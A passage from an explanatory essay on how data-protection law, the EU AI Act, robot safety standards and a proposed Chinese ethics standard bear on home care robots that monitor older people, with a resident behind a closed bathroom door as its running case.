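Tests can miss changes in cases they don't include, and Ramanayake and Nallur warn that a robot that handles all of their scenarios well is not necessarily ethical. Refusing updates is also risky, because the same update may contain an urgent fix for a security flaw like the one in the DJI Romo vacuum. Makers could release security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. But when the decision software runs on the company's servers, the household may be unable to go back to an older version.

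### What data-protection law settles

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) decides part of the trade-off before a designer chooses any weights. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, which is called data minimisation. If a depth camera would detect a fall as reliably as a colour camera, the robot should use the depth camera. This resembles the test for less intrusive measures that German courts apply before balancing rights. Data minimisation settles only the easy cases, where the robot can protect privacy better without reducing safety.

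Article 6 of the GDPR permits the processing of personal data when it is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", which the preamble describes as those essential for life. For health data, Article 9 adds that the person must be physically or legally incapable of consenting. A robot that looks at an unconscious resident and reports her condition to an ambulance crew fits these provisions well, but one that films her all day in case she falls does not, because she can be asked for consent while she is well.

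The hard case is again the closed door after 20 minutes of silence. The regulation sets no probability above which looking becomes necessary, but a camera is hard to call necessary before the robot has tried knocking. The regulation also covers only data handling, so it does not protect her solitude from a robot that records nothing.

Families often fall outside these rules because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means of processing personal data, so a robot's maker may have duties even when the family member who bought the robot has none.

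In June 2026 the Spanish data-protection agency, the AEPD, explained how this applies to cameras in older people's homes. According to AEPD's *Orientaciones para la instalación y uso de videocámaras* (2026), such cameras are neither automatically lawful nor generally forbidden. If only relatives see the images and use them only for care, the household exemption can apply. The agency still advises families to:

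- make sure the older person knows about the cameras and accepts them, as far as her health allows
- let her object or change her mind at any time
- consider alarms and telecare services that intrude less
- avoid cameras that run all the time where a less intrusive alternative exists, such as one that turns on after a fall
- limit which rooms the cameras cover, who can see the images and how long anyone keeps them

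The exemption ends when the cameras regularly record outsiders, such as professional carers or domestic staff. The family must then tell the workers clearly about the cameras, preferably in writing, and must not use the cameras to monitor them continuously. The guidance also bans cameras in bathrooms and toilets without exception, but it states this ban only for homes where people work. The ban would often apply to residents who need a care robot, because many of them also have carers.

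The agency wrote for cameras in general and does not discuss robots. A fixed camera is in the bathroom only if someone installs it there, but a robot can carry its camera in unless software stops it. The agency prefers a camera that turns on only when someone may have fallen, but it does not want cameras in bathrooms, so its advice conflicts when the possible fall is in a bathroom. A robot can avoid this conflict by entering with a non-imaging sensor or fetching a carer.

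The AEPD also disagrees with how agencies market audio monitoring. Comfort Keepers says Sensi protects a parent's dignity because it has no cameras, but the AEPD considers recorded sound much more intrusive than images and generally advises families to avoid it. The advice in its one-page summary, *Uso de videocámaras en hogares con personas mayores*, is to record images only.

### The EU AI Act, robot standards and China's proposal

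The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system does. People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A client's home is also a carer's workplace, so a product that analysed the mood of everyone in the room could break this rule if an agency in Europe used it to assess its staff.

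The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort emergency calls and some safety components of regulated products. Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on its purpose and the product law that covers it. Providers of such systems must manage risks, make human oversight possible and build in automatic logs. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. That is far longer than the week suggested above for sensor data, but a log of decisions could meet the requirement without storing pictures. These duties did not yet apply in 2026.

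Technical standards cover injuries more fully than privacy. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, first published in 2014, covers harm from a robot's wrong decisions as well as dangers such as collisions. A manufacturer could use it to argue that a robot must not ignore a person's collapse, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give an intrusion on privacy. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, treats loss of privacy as a hazard to assess alongside physical ones, but leaves the designer to decide how much of that hazard is acceptable.

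China may go further. On 2 December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the standard would require informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data and automatic safeguards in private settings. Makers would have to delete data within set periods and erase everything when a robot is scrapped. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier, which would help an investigator match a log to its robot. According to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 December, and none of the rules were yet in force.

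How the robot should act in the bathroom depends almost entirely on how the standard's final text defines an automatic safeguard. If the robot had to turn its camera off whenever it entered a bathroom, the rule would protect the resident's privacy on every ordinary visit, but the robot could not see her if she had collapsed. If the standard allowed an exception for emergencies, it would have to specify how much evidence of an emergency the robot needs before it may turn the camera back on.
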